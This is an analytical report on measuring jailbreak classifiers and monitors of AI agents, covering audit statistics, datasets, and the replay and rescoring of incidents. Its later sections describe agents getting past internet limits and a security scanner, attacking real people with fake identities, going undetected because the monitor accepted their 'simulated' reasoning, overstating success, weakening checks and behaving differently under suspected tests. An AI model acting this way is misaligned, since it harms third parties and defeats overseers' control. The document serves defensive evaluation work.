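*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One of the two test sets had 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's published rates imply that the JailbreakBench judge labelled 85 answers as successful, but people agreed on only 55. The best judge, JADES, labelled 77, and people agreed on 67.

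Even a judge that rarely mistakes failures for successes can produce a list of successes that is mostly failures. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its judge missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks that people considered successful and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. Suppose a log has 10,000 attempts, of which 200 succeeded. This judge would list about 153 real successes and 225 failures. If a classifier flags 90% of successes and 60% of failures, its recall would be 72% on that list, compared with 90% on real successes. People should therefore check the judge's list before anyone calculates recall on it, and read a sample of the answers that the judge rejected.

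### What shapes a jailbreak log

The previous classifier strongly affects what the log records. When it blocks a prompt, the chatbot never answers, so the company knows that someone tried a jailbreak but not whether it would have worked. The evaluator can find out by sending the prompt to the same model without the classifier, in a closed test environment. Piet and colleagues had to use a substitute, the open model Mistral-7B, so they counted a jailbreak as successful if it worked on Mistral.

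Reports add a different selection of cases. People who write successful jailbreaks have little reason to report them unless the company pays a bounty. Methods that spread on public forums are much easier to find, because staff can search the log for the same wording. Rare attacks can also be missed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a system that looks for new kinds of harmful request in a security company's traffic. It groups unusual conversations and sends only groups of at least 30 to human reviewers. If one careful attacker made the same request five times, the group would be too small for review.

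Attackers also change their method when a classifier blocks them. Suppose someone tries ten versions of a jailbreak, and the classifier blocks the first nine but misses the tenth, which works. It caught 90% of the attempts but did not stop the attacker. If the company bans the account after three blocked attempts, the attacker may continue from a new one and succeed. The log would then appear to show two people, one who was stopped and one who succeeded. The evaluator should link accounts where possible, report recall per attacker as well as per attempt, and mark sequences that ended in a ban as incomplete.

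A more basic problem is that the people in the log were trying to get past the old classifier and would have written different prompts against the new one. A new classifier can therefore do well on every method that beat the old one and still fail once attackers look for its own weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues replaced Anthropic's earlier classifiers after testers found two kinds of attack that evaded them, and note that attackers usually find new methods against defences that used to work.

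*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) disputes the idea of an escalating arms race, because it found that jailbreaks in real conversations had not grown more complex over time and were not much more complex than ordinary conversations. This is somewhat reassuring about the average user, but a simple prompt can still be new to a classifier.

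### Ten months of jailbreaks from 2023

Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to measure how quickly a detector goes out of date. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. Chatbots and jailbreaks have changed so much since then that the numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but a company with timestamped logs could copy the design.

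About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and kept 76 jailbreaks. For each day they drew ten at random, using one of two rules with equal probability:

- A novice picks a jailbreak with a probability proportional to its net votes, meaning upvotes minus downvotes.
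- An experienced user picks one with a probability proportional to how fast its net votes are rising.

They then attached a different harmful request to each one. Most of the other 900 jailbreaks came from the researchers' relabelled version of JailbreakHub, a collection from forums such as Reddit and Discord. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

Most of the jailbreaks therefore simulate what people might have used, based on votes. The 3,000 draws repeat the same 76 jailbreaks about 39 times each, so they provide far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. The dates are also approximate, because Piet and colleagues treated each jailbreak as new on the day its net votes peaked. Some had probably been circulating for weeks by then.

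The detector was a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on the first month of data. With no further changes, its miss rate at a 0.1% false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then tried retraining it every week. In one version, people labelled all the new prompts. In the other, called self-labelling, the current detector labelled them, and the researchers trained the next detector as if those labels were correct. These are the average miss rates over the nine months:

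| Detector | Misses at a 1% false positive rate | Misses at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-labelling cut misses from about 4% to 0.3% at the stricter setting, without new human labels. Comparing across the two columns, with the unchanged detector at 1% and the retrained one at 0.1%, would make the improvement look half as large as it was.

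The stricter column is also less certain than it looks, because 0.1% of the harmless prompts is only about 20 prompts. Some of the prompts labelled harmless may also be jailbreaks. To remove jailbreaks from WildChat, the researchers read only the 1,200 prompts whose answers an automatic filter had flagged, and found 54. Failed jailbreaks that produced a harmless answer would have stayed in the data.

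### Why self-labelling fails on new methods

Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks in this dataset changed slowly. Each week's detector detected nearly all of the following week's jailbreaks, so its labels were almost always right. Self-labelling also needed enough human-labelled data to start with. When people labelled only the first week instead of the first month, the self-labelling detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly worse than not retraining (2.0%).

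If a detector mistakes a new kind of jailbreak for a harmless prompt, self-labelling trains the next version to classify such prompts as harmless. Piet and colleagues tested this with two automated methods of generating jailbreaks that were not in the dataset. Of the prompts that produced harmful answers, the self-labelling detector caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other.

Their other detector, which recognises jailbreaks by their effect, caught 51% and 79%. It first checks whether the chatbot gave a harmful answer. If so, it separates the jailbreak's wording from the request and tries that wording with ten other harmful requests. It raises a flag if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. It works on unfamiliar wording, but can find a jailbreak only after the chatbot has answered. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new jailbreak methods for analysts to examine.

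The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or try to get around it. It also leaves out attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks written for one specific request, and its main dataset has no machine-generated jailbreaks. Methods that people kept private are unlikely to appear in data from public websites. The jailbreaks may also have leaked into Llama 3.2's pretraining data, because they had been public for months when Meta released the model in 2024. If they did, even the detector trained only on the first month had an unfair advantage, and a detector without that advantage would have gone out of date faster.

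### Evidence from 2026

More recent studies also find that classifiers do poorly on new attacks, but they measure it differently. On 30 March 2026, the security company Sangfor deployed a new version of its guardrail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, which Sangfor staff co-wrote, tested that version on six threats that got past it over the next three months. The guardrail's F1 ranged from 22% to 84% on these threats, compared with 77% to 94% on six general benchmarks.

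The scores are low partly because Sangfor chose the threats based on the guardrail's past misses, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of all jailbreaks it missed. F1 also does not distinguish missed harmful prompts from harmless prompts flagged by mistake. On role-play jailbreaks, where F1 was 84%, the guardrail caught 97% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. On requests for help with gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful prompts.

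Sangfor retrained the guardrail after each threat, and each new version had an F1 of about 97% or more on the threat that prompted it. Unlike Piet and colleagues' self-labelling detector, this system starts retraining only after people confirm the threat, which takes about two hours. According to the paper, this check makes it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a language that the models generating the training examples handle poorly.

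A classifier's performance drops by different amounts depending on which attacks are new to it. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 percentage points. A company therefore can't take the 5.5% from 2023, or any other single figure, as a typical miss rate for an ageing classifier.

Researchers have also tried to detect when a new jailbreak method appears. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) inserted real jailbreaks into a stream of prompts at a chosen moment and detected the change in 17 of 20 runs. The runs reused a small set of prompts and, as the paper states, did not test how attacks change naturally over time.

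*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui et al., 2026) tests two detectors that look for a run of prompts unlike any known attack method. One, Persist-3, found 45.8% of unfamiliar sources, and the other found 64.8%. Adding either one to an existing classifier raised the share of originally successful jailbreaks caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. But Persist-3 bases each decision on the last 12 prompts, so it would have few prompts to judge from if a company examined each account separately and banned users after three attempts.

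### Separating old failures from new ones

A classifier's score on a log that mixes familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks depends on the mixture. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024), in *BELLS*, proposed three separate groups of tests for the safeguards around language models:

| Group | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Established failures | Existing benchmarks for well-defined problems | Comparing safeguards on known problems |
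| Emerging failures | Small tests of recent problems, some kept private and run by outsiders | Estimating how well a safeguard catches problems its developers didn't know about |
| Next-generation systems | Transcripts from AI agents and groups of agents, including deliberately caused failures | Developing safeguards for systems that don't yet have any |

A company can sort its own log into the same established and emerging groups by checking whether each method was known when the team last changed the classifier. After each update, the methods the team has just trained on become established, and the team has to refill the emerging group with newer ones.

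Dorn and colleagues had built only one test, from the third group, when they published the proposal. It consisted of 200 transcripts of an AI agent playing text adventure games, and in half of them the agent was instructed to behave unethically. The researchers did not measure how well any safeguard handled emerging failures.

The successor, described by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, addresses a more practical question, which is what a company gives up in false alarms, speed and cost to get a given detection rate. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated classifiers and general language models with a short prompt asking whether a text was harmful. For jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues ran 19 of these systems on 19,049 prompts from four collections. Some of the results were:

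| System | Type | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated classifier | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | General model | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 |
| PIGuard | Dedicated classifier | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 |

Lakera Guard would rank first on recall alone, but it flagged four out of five harmless prompts. Many of the harmless prompts put a harmless request inside the wording of a jailbreak, and Waibl and colleagues labelled them harmless because they judged the request rather than the wording. A company that counts any use of such wording as a jailbreak attempt would consider many of Lakera Guard's flags correct. The false positive rates in this table are not comparable with the 0.1% and 1% in JailbreaksOverTime,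 because the harmless prompts there came from ordinary conversations.

Seventeen of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of the harmful prompts when the researchers drew the request as a picture made of text characters, a weakness that the averages hide. The test is also less varied than the number of prompts suggests, because 9,069 of them are variations on just 11 requests. BELLS-O includes no attacks spread over several messages and no traffic from a live product. It groups its own jailbreaks by technique instead of by age, so it does not show how well a classifier detects methods newer than the classifier.

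### An audit of 200 logged jailbreaks

Suppose a company has a log of a million prompts and a record of 200 jailbreak attempts found in it. Its previous classifier found 120, and another 50 came from reports. The remaining 30 came from a random audit, in which reviewers read 30,000 prompts drawn from the whole log, including those the previous classifier had blocked. (The 30 include any that the classifier or a report had also found.) The company now runs a new classifier on all 200:

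| Discovery route | Jailbreaks | New classifier flags | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous classifier | 120 | 118 | 98.3% | 94% to nearly 100% |
| Reports | 50 | 40 | 80% | 66% to 90% |
| Random audit | 30 | 15 | 50% | 31% to 69% |
| Whole record | 200 | 173 | 86.5% | 81% to 91% |

The new classifier catches 98.3% of the jailbreaks the old one caught. This is a regression test for a company deciding whether to replace the old classifier, and someone should look at the two misses. The new classifier catches 80% of the jailbreaks people report, a figure that may matter most to the team that answers complaints.

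The 50% figure estimates what share of the jailbreak attempts in the traffic the classifier catches, which is what most people would want to know. The 30 audited cases are the only ones that were found without first attracting attention. The interval is wide, but even its upper end is far below 86.5%.

The 86.5% measures only how much of this particular record the classifier flags, which depends on how the company compiled the record. If the previous classifier had contributed 1,000 cases instead of 120, and the new one had flagged the same share of them, overall recall would have been 96%, even though the new classifier would be no better at catching jailbreaks.

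The audit found 30 jailbreaks in 30,000 prompts, which suggests that the whole log contains about 1,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 700 to 1,400. The record therefore probably covers only about a fifth of them.

If reviewers had read only prompts that the previous classifier had not flagged, the 50% would be the new classifier's recall on jailbreaks the previous one missed. The 30 cases would stand for about 1,000 missed jailbreaks, of which the new classifier would catch about 500. Adding the 118 it flagged of the 120 that the previous classifier found gives 618 out of 1,120, an overall recall of 55%. The correction is small here because the previous classifier had found so few of the jailbreaks, and it would be large if that classifier had found most of them.

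All of these figures cover jailbreak attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Suppose ten of the 30 audited jailbreaks had produced a harmful answer and the new classifier had flagged three of those ten. Its recall on successful jailbreaks would be 30%, with an interval from about 7% to 65%. That is too uncertain to publish as an estimate, but it would be a good reason to examine the seven misses before deploying the classifier.

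The audit provides a false positive rate without any extra review, because people have already read the other 29,970 prompts and found them harmless. If the new classifier flags 30 of them, its false positive rate is 0.1%, and about one in three of all its flags is a real jailbreak attempt. A company that publishes the 50% recall should publish the false positive rate next to it.

Neither figure predicts what will happen once the new classifier starts blocking people. Anthropic ran its newest system on live traffic for a month from December 2025 without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. That includes correct flags, so it isn't a false positive rate. Such a trial shows how many flags to expect, but not how attackers will adapt, because they have no reason to change their behaviour while nothing is blocking them. The company should repeat the random audit a few weeks after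 switching the classifier on. It would need a larger sample to detect anything short of a very large drop, because even a fall from 15 of 30 to 9 of 30 could be chance.

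## Worked case: a monitor scored on logs of misbehaving AI agents

A company can test a new classifier on an old jailbreak. Old incidents involving AI agents are harder to reuse, because a monitor that interrupts an agent changes what the agent does next, and an agent given the same task twice may misbehave only once. The evaluator must either score the monitor on the stored transcript or run the agent again.

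### OpenAI's replay of its own incidents

In the test it published in July 2026, OpenAI again ran the agent, an internal model designed to work on one problem for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the agent sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task. In one case, it got past the limits on its internet access and published its results on a public site, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. In another, it got past a security scanner that had blocked it and told the user what it was doing.

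Controls that judge one action at a time can miss this kind of behaviour, because each step may look acceptable even if the whole sequence isn't. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole session so far and can pause it and alert the user. It also gave the model more training, including practice at remembering instructions over long sessions. Before restoring limited access, it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards switched on. It published few details of the result:

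| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| How many situations did it replay? | "A small set" |
| How many times did it run each one? | No figure |
| What share of misaligned actions did the safeguards catch? | "Considerably more" than before, with no rate |
| How serious were the misses? | All low-severity, with three examples |
| Who judged severity, and did they already know what the monitor had missed? | Not stated |
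| How often did the safeguards interrupt harmless work? | No rate, though the first version was "deliberately conservative" |
| Did it replay the original model or the retrained one? | Not stated |

Without counts, "considerably more" could describe very different results. Suppose earlier safeguards caught misconduct in three of ten situations. When the company replays each situation once, the agent misbehaves in six, and the new safeguards catch five of those. The catch rate is 83% if the company divides by the six replays with misconduct, and 50% if it divides by all ten. The old safeguards might also have caught four of those six, in which case the new ones caught only one more. To find out, the company would have to run both sets of safeguards on the same replays.

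The severity of the misses is also a matter of judgement. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model used broader permissions than it needed. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In the last, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it could control on one machine, but the command timed out. That miss looks minor judged by what happened, but less so judged by what the command could have done. Graders who know that the monitor missed an action may also be inclined to rate it as minor, so they should grade every misaligned action before seeing which ones the monitor flagged.

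OpenAI has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt harmless work less often. It aims to do this without weakening them, but such changes often also let some misconduct through, and the replay tested an earlier version. OpenAI also designed the safeguards after studying these same failures. The replay is therefore useful mainly as a regression test, and the company should repeat it after each adjustment.

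### What rescoring and replay hold fixed

In a footnote, OpenAI explains that a replayed run may not contain the same misaligned action as the original, because the model behaves partly at random and the reconstruction is imperfect. Rescoring avoids both problems, but it can't show how the agent would have responded to the monitor.

| | Rescoring a stored transcript | Replaying the situation |
|---|---|---|
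| Agent's actions | Fixed | Vary from run to run |
| Environment | Fixed, as the log recorded it | Rebuilt, possibly with errors |
| Meaning of a run with no flag | The monitor missed the incident | The monitor missed something, or there was nothing to catch |
| What it can't show | What the agent would have done after a block | Whether the monitor would have caught the original incident |
| Runs needed per incident | One, or a few if the monitor's answers vary | Many |

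Rescoring keeps the agent's actions fixed, so an evaluator can change one part of the monitor's input and measure the effect. Anthropic did this in its September 2026 test on three break-ins by Claude models. The test also covered its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the agent has finished. In the worst incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed only the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

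The monitor could detect a break-in by an internal research model only from the model's reasoning. It flagged nothing in the model's actions or their results. Anthropic thinks it would have caught the incident, but only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. An evaluator should therefore rescore each incident with and without the agent's reasoning. A company could also run both versions of the monitor live and investigate if either raises a flag, although that would produce more false alarms.

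The research model's incident also shows that what ends up in a transcript can depend heavily on chance. In the original run, the model backed off when it recognised its target as a real company. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed off in only about 5.5% of runs. In the others, it may not have written anything the monitor would have flagged, so catching the stored transcript is weak evidence that the monitor would catch another incident of the same kind.

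Rescoring is also less informative about what happens after the monitor would first have stepped in. For example, the coding-agent classifier's 66% denial rate in the Mythos 5 incident is based on the assumption that the model would have carried on exactly as in the transcript. Anthropic therefore also ran a few tests in which the model saw that the classifier had blocked an action and then chose what to do next. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Claude Opus 4.7, which was responsible for another of the break-ins, generally gave up its attack. Anthropic did not run enough of these tests to estimate how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got through.

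This method, called resampling, keeps the transcript up to a chosen point and lets the agent act freely from there, so it falls between rescoring and a full replay.

### How many replays it takes

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shows how much behaviour can vary between runs. In July 2026, the institute gave AI agents a hacking exercise with open internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve it. The institute had no monitor watching the agents themselves and discovered this because its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving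 a test machine.

Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which the institute had run 43 times, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes. At that rate, a single replay would have a 79% chance of showing no misconduct at all. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here p is the share of runs with misconduct. If p is 9 in 43, the answer is 13 runs. The attack on the software project happened in only one of the 43 runs, so it could take about 130 runs to see something like it again. These figures are rough because the 43 runs were not identical. The institute was comparing two test networks, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible.

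Measuring a monitor's recall takes even more runs, because only runs with misconduct count. At Mythos 5's rate, collecting the 59 cases needed to show 95% recall would take about 280 replays. All 59 would come from the same situation, so they would provide little evidence about other kinds of incident.

Researchers can save time by starting just before the misconduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) did this for the institute's own incident. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work so far, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took such a summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access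 responded to the model's actions, so it couldn't harm anyone.

Even with 16 pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, about four pieces were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. After only one run, they would probably have concluded that the instruction worked. Even after 25, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

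These replays measured the agent's behaviour, not a monitor's recall. A company could run its monitor on the resulting transcripts, but it would first have to check whether the agent had recognised the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the experiment for this reason. In a separate evaluation with 100 invented scenarios, that model wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. A monitor's score on transcripts containing such statements may not carry over to real incidents, where an agent would have less reason to make them.

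Recognising a test can also make an agent behave better. In the same 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, whereas the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 1%. But the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. If an agent behaves well only because it suspects a test, a replay will give the monitor few cases to catch.

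### How far OpenAI's result goes

OpenAI reports that better results on the evaluations it built from its incidents led to safer behaviour in production. This is stronger evidence than a high score on the incidents alone, because it suggests that fixing known failures also helped in ordinary work. The result is consistent with the poor forecasts that Williams and colleagues got from past prompts, because OpenAI worked directly on the failures it had found, while they tried to forecast changes across many kinds of misbehaviour. But OpenAI gives no figures, and because it changed the model's training, the monitoring and the users' controls before restoring access, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

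Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing a candid account, but objected that the new safeguards address failures OpenAI already knew about. He found no explanation of why the previous system had caught the misconduct only after the fact, or of how the new one would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated. Replaying old incidents can't show whether it would. A company could partly test this by withholding one kind of incident from the people who build the monitor, then running the monitor on it. The result would show how well the monitor handles behaviour its builders hadn't prepared for, but not behaviour that no one at the company has ever seen.

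OpenAI also reports that it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. Mowshowitz takes "serious" to imply that there were probably less serious ones. He also notes that the known escapes by AI models have mostly been discovered because the models reported that they had finished a task. If a model escaped for some other reason, people might never find out.

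How reassuring a clean period is depends on the number of sessions and on how likely the company was to notice a circumvention. The 95% upper limit used earlier for clean audits, 3 ÷ N for N sessions, rises if the company would have noticed only a share r of serious circumventions:

3 ÷ (N × r)

With 3,000 sessions, the limit is 0.1% if the company would notice every serious circumvention, and 0.5%, or 15 sessions, if it would notice only a fifth of them. OpenAI doesn't publish N, and r is what a test of the monitor is supposed to measure. If the company relies on the same monitor to notice circumventions, a period in which it notices none may only mean that the monitor is missing them.

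### Following a flag to a person

GovAI gave little weight to OpenAI's earlier finding that its monitor flags everything employees flag. It also examined how the companies use planted cases, which they call synthetic attacks. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones reach a person, and later filters can discard them first.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50. If staff picked those 50 at random, a flagged incident would have a one-in-2,000 chance of being reviewed. The odds are probably much better for a serious incident, since AI systems often review flagged cases first and pass on a selection. But a test that only checks whether the monitor flagged an incident doesn't cover how the transcripts for staff review are chosen.

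GovAI makes five recommendations for companies that monitor their own agents:

| Recommendation | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs that monitors read, for each type of deployment | Misconduct in places where no monitor is running |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring system sends to human review | Attacks that the monitor misses or a later filter discards |
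| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Attacks that a person reads and dismisses |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Flags that arrive after the damage is done |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks that the company is worried about | Good results on attacks that are unrealistically easy to catch |

Suppose a company publishes only its monitor's catch rate, which is 90% on synthetic attacks. A later filter forwards two-thirds of the flagged attacks to reviewers, so reviewers see 60% of all the synthetic attacks. They escalate three-quarters of those, or 45% of the total. If the monitor reads only 80% of the company's agent activity, and real attacks are equally likely in the activity it reads and the activity it doesn't, and as easy to catch as the synthetic ones, the company would act on 36% of real attacks.

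Outside evaluators have begun to check parts of this process. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR's pilot assessment covered most of the questions about which activity the monitors read and how accurate they are. The paper suggests that future assessments also examine how quickly someone reviews a flag and whether the company acts on it. The results can go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitoring.

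### Who decides what counts as misbehaviour

Recall also depends on who decided that the agent misbehaved. Two groups of researchers studied coding agents using partly the same data but produced very different records.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions of developers working with coding agents. It counted an episode of misalignment only if the developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. The language model GPT-5.4 picked out candidate episodes, then checked each one against quotations from the session. The check reduced 29,896 candidates to 16,118 episodes.

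The other group had an AI judge search 8,600 sessions for agents that overstated their success or that weakened or skipped checks on their work without permission. The judge counted these cases whether or not the developer had objected. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection that Tang and colleagues also used, and the rest came from the group's own work with coding agents. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.8% contained a severe case of overstated success and 1.9% a severe case of weakened or skipped checks.

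| | Record of developers' objections | Record of the AI judge's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 78 episodes per 100 sessions | Severe cases of each behaviour in about 2 of every 100 sessions |
| Typical entry | An agent builds an endlessly scrolling page when the developer wanted numbered pages | An agent switches off a required review and merges its own code |
| What it leaves out | Misconduct that the developer didn't notice, or fixed without comment | Other kinds of misconduct, and severe cases that the transcript alone can't prove |

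Neither record would be a good test on its own for a company worried about serious misconduct. Most of the developers' objections concern everyday problems, and 90.5% of the episodes wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust rather than causing irreversible damage. The record of objections could also omit an agent that hid what it had done, because the developer would not have known to object. The AI judge can find such cases, but only if they fit one of its two categories.

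Both groups checked their methods, mainly for false alarms. Two experts reviewed 200 of the episodes that Tang and colleagues had kept and judged 93% to be genuine. To look for missed episodes, annotators rated how complete the results were for 30 sessions, and the average was 1.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. This suggests that the method found most episodes of the kind it was designed to find. The average is about 88% of the maximum score, but that isn't recall, because the annotators rated whole sessions instead of counting episodes. The ratings also don't cover misconduct that developers let pass.

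Severity was especially hard to judge. GPT-5.4 also classified the episodes. Its labels matched the experts' agreed labels 82% of the time on average, but only 64% for the severity of the damage. Before discussing the cases, the experts had given the same severity rating in only 71% of them. If a company says that its monitor missed only low-severity incidents, it should therefore have at least two people grade the severity of each incident, and it should report how often they agreed.

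The group with the AI judge tested its instructions on 100 random sessions, rewrote them after checking the cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small set of human labels. A second model then argued against each severe finding. This should have removed many false alarms, but it could do little about misconduct the judge had overlooked. The group published no recall figure. The researchers say omissions were particularly hard to spot, such as an agent declaring its work ready without starting a required review. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from a single user, so they resemble a campaign more than independent incidents.

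Each record also creates its own problem for testing a monitor. The transcripts in the record of objections include the developer's complaint, so a monitor could score well just by recognising annoyed developers. The evaluator should cut each transcript off before the complaint. Testing a monitor built on Claude Opus 5 against the AI judge's record could be partly circular, because the judge used the same model.

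### A test design for an agent monitor

Suppose a company wants to replace its old agent monitor with a new one. It first defines misconduct in a way that doesn't depend on whether anyone complained, then collects incidents from staff reports, AI judges and random audits. People who can't see either monitor's flags grade the severity of each incident. The company then freezes both monitors and rescores the original transcripts, with and without the agent's reasoning, to see whether each monitor would have flagged what actually happened.

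For the replays, it picks ten of the situations and runs the agent 40 times in each, with simulated tools so that nothing real can break. Both monitors score every run silently. Reviewers read the 400 runs without seeing the flags and find misconduct in 80:

| | Old monitor | New monitor | New monitor with a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with misconduct flagged, out of 80 | 40 (50%) | 60 (75%) | 52 (65%) |
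| Harmless runs flagged, out of 320 | 8 (2.5%) | 16 (5%) | 8 (2.5%) |

The new monitor catches more misconduct than the old one, but it also raises twice as many false alarms. When both monitors are set to the same false positive rate, its lead shrinks from 25 points to 15. The company can make this comparison because both monitors scored the same runs. If it had compared the new monitor's results on replays with the old monitor's results on the original incidents, some of the difference could have come from the agent behaving differently in the replays.

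The 320 harmless runs are matched sessions, so the company still needs a random sample of ordinary traffic to estimate how often the monitor raises false alarms in everyday use. It should also publish results for each of the ten situations. If 60 of the 80 misbehaving runs came from two situations, the 65% figure would mostly reflect those two.

Next, the company repeats the 400 runs with the new monitor able to pause the agent. If the agent causes harm in 12 of these runs, compared with 50 of the original 400, the monitor has prevented about three-quarters of the harm in these situations. Unlike a figure from rescoring, this one accounts for agents that try another route after a block. It could be lower than the recall if many flags come too late to prevent harm.

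The company knew about all ten situations, so it should ask people outside the monitor's team to design synthetic attacks of kinds the team hasn't prepared for. It can send these through the live monitoring system without warning the reviewers, then count how many a person escalates and measure how long that takes. To estimate what still goes unnoticed, it has to read a random sample of sessions the new monitor didn't flag, including sessions from any part of the company where the old monitor wasn't running.
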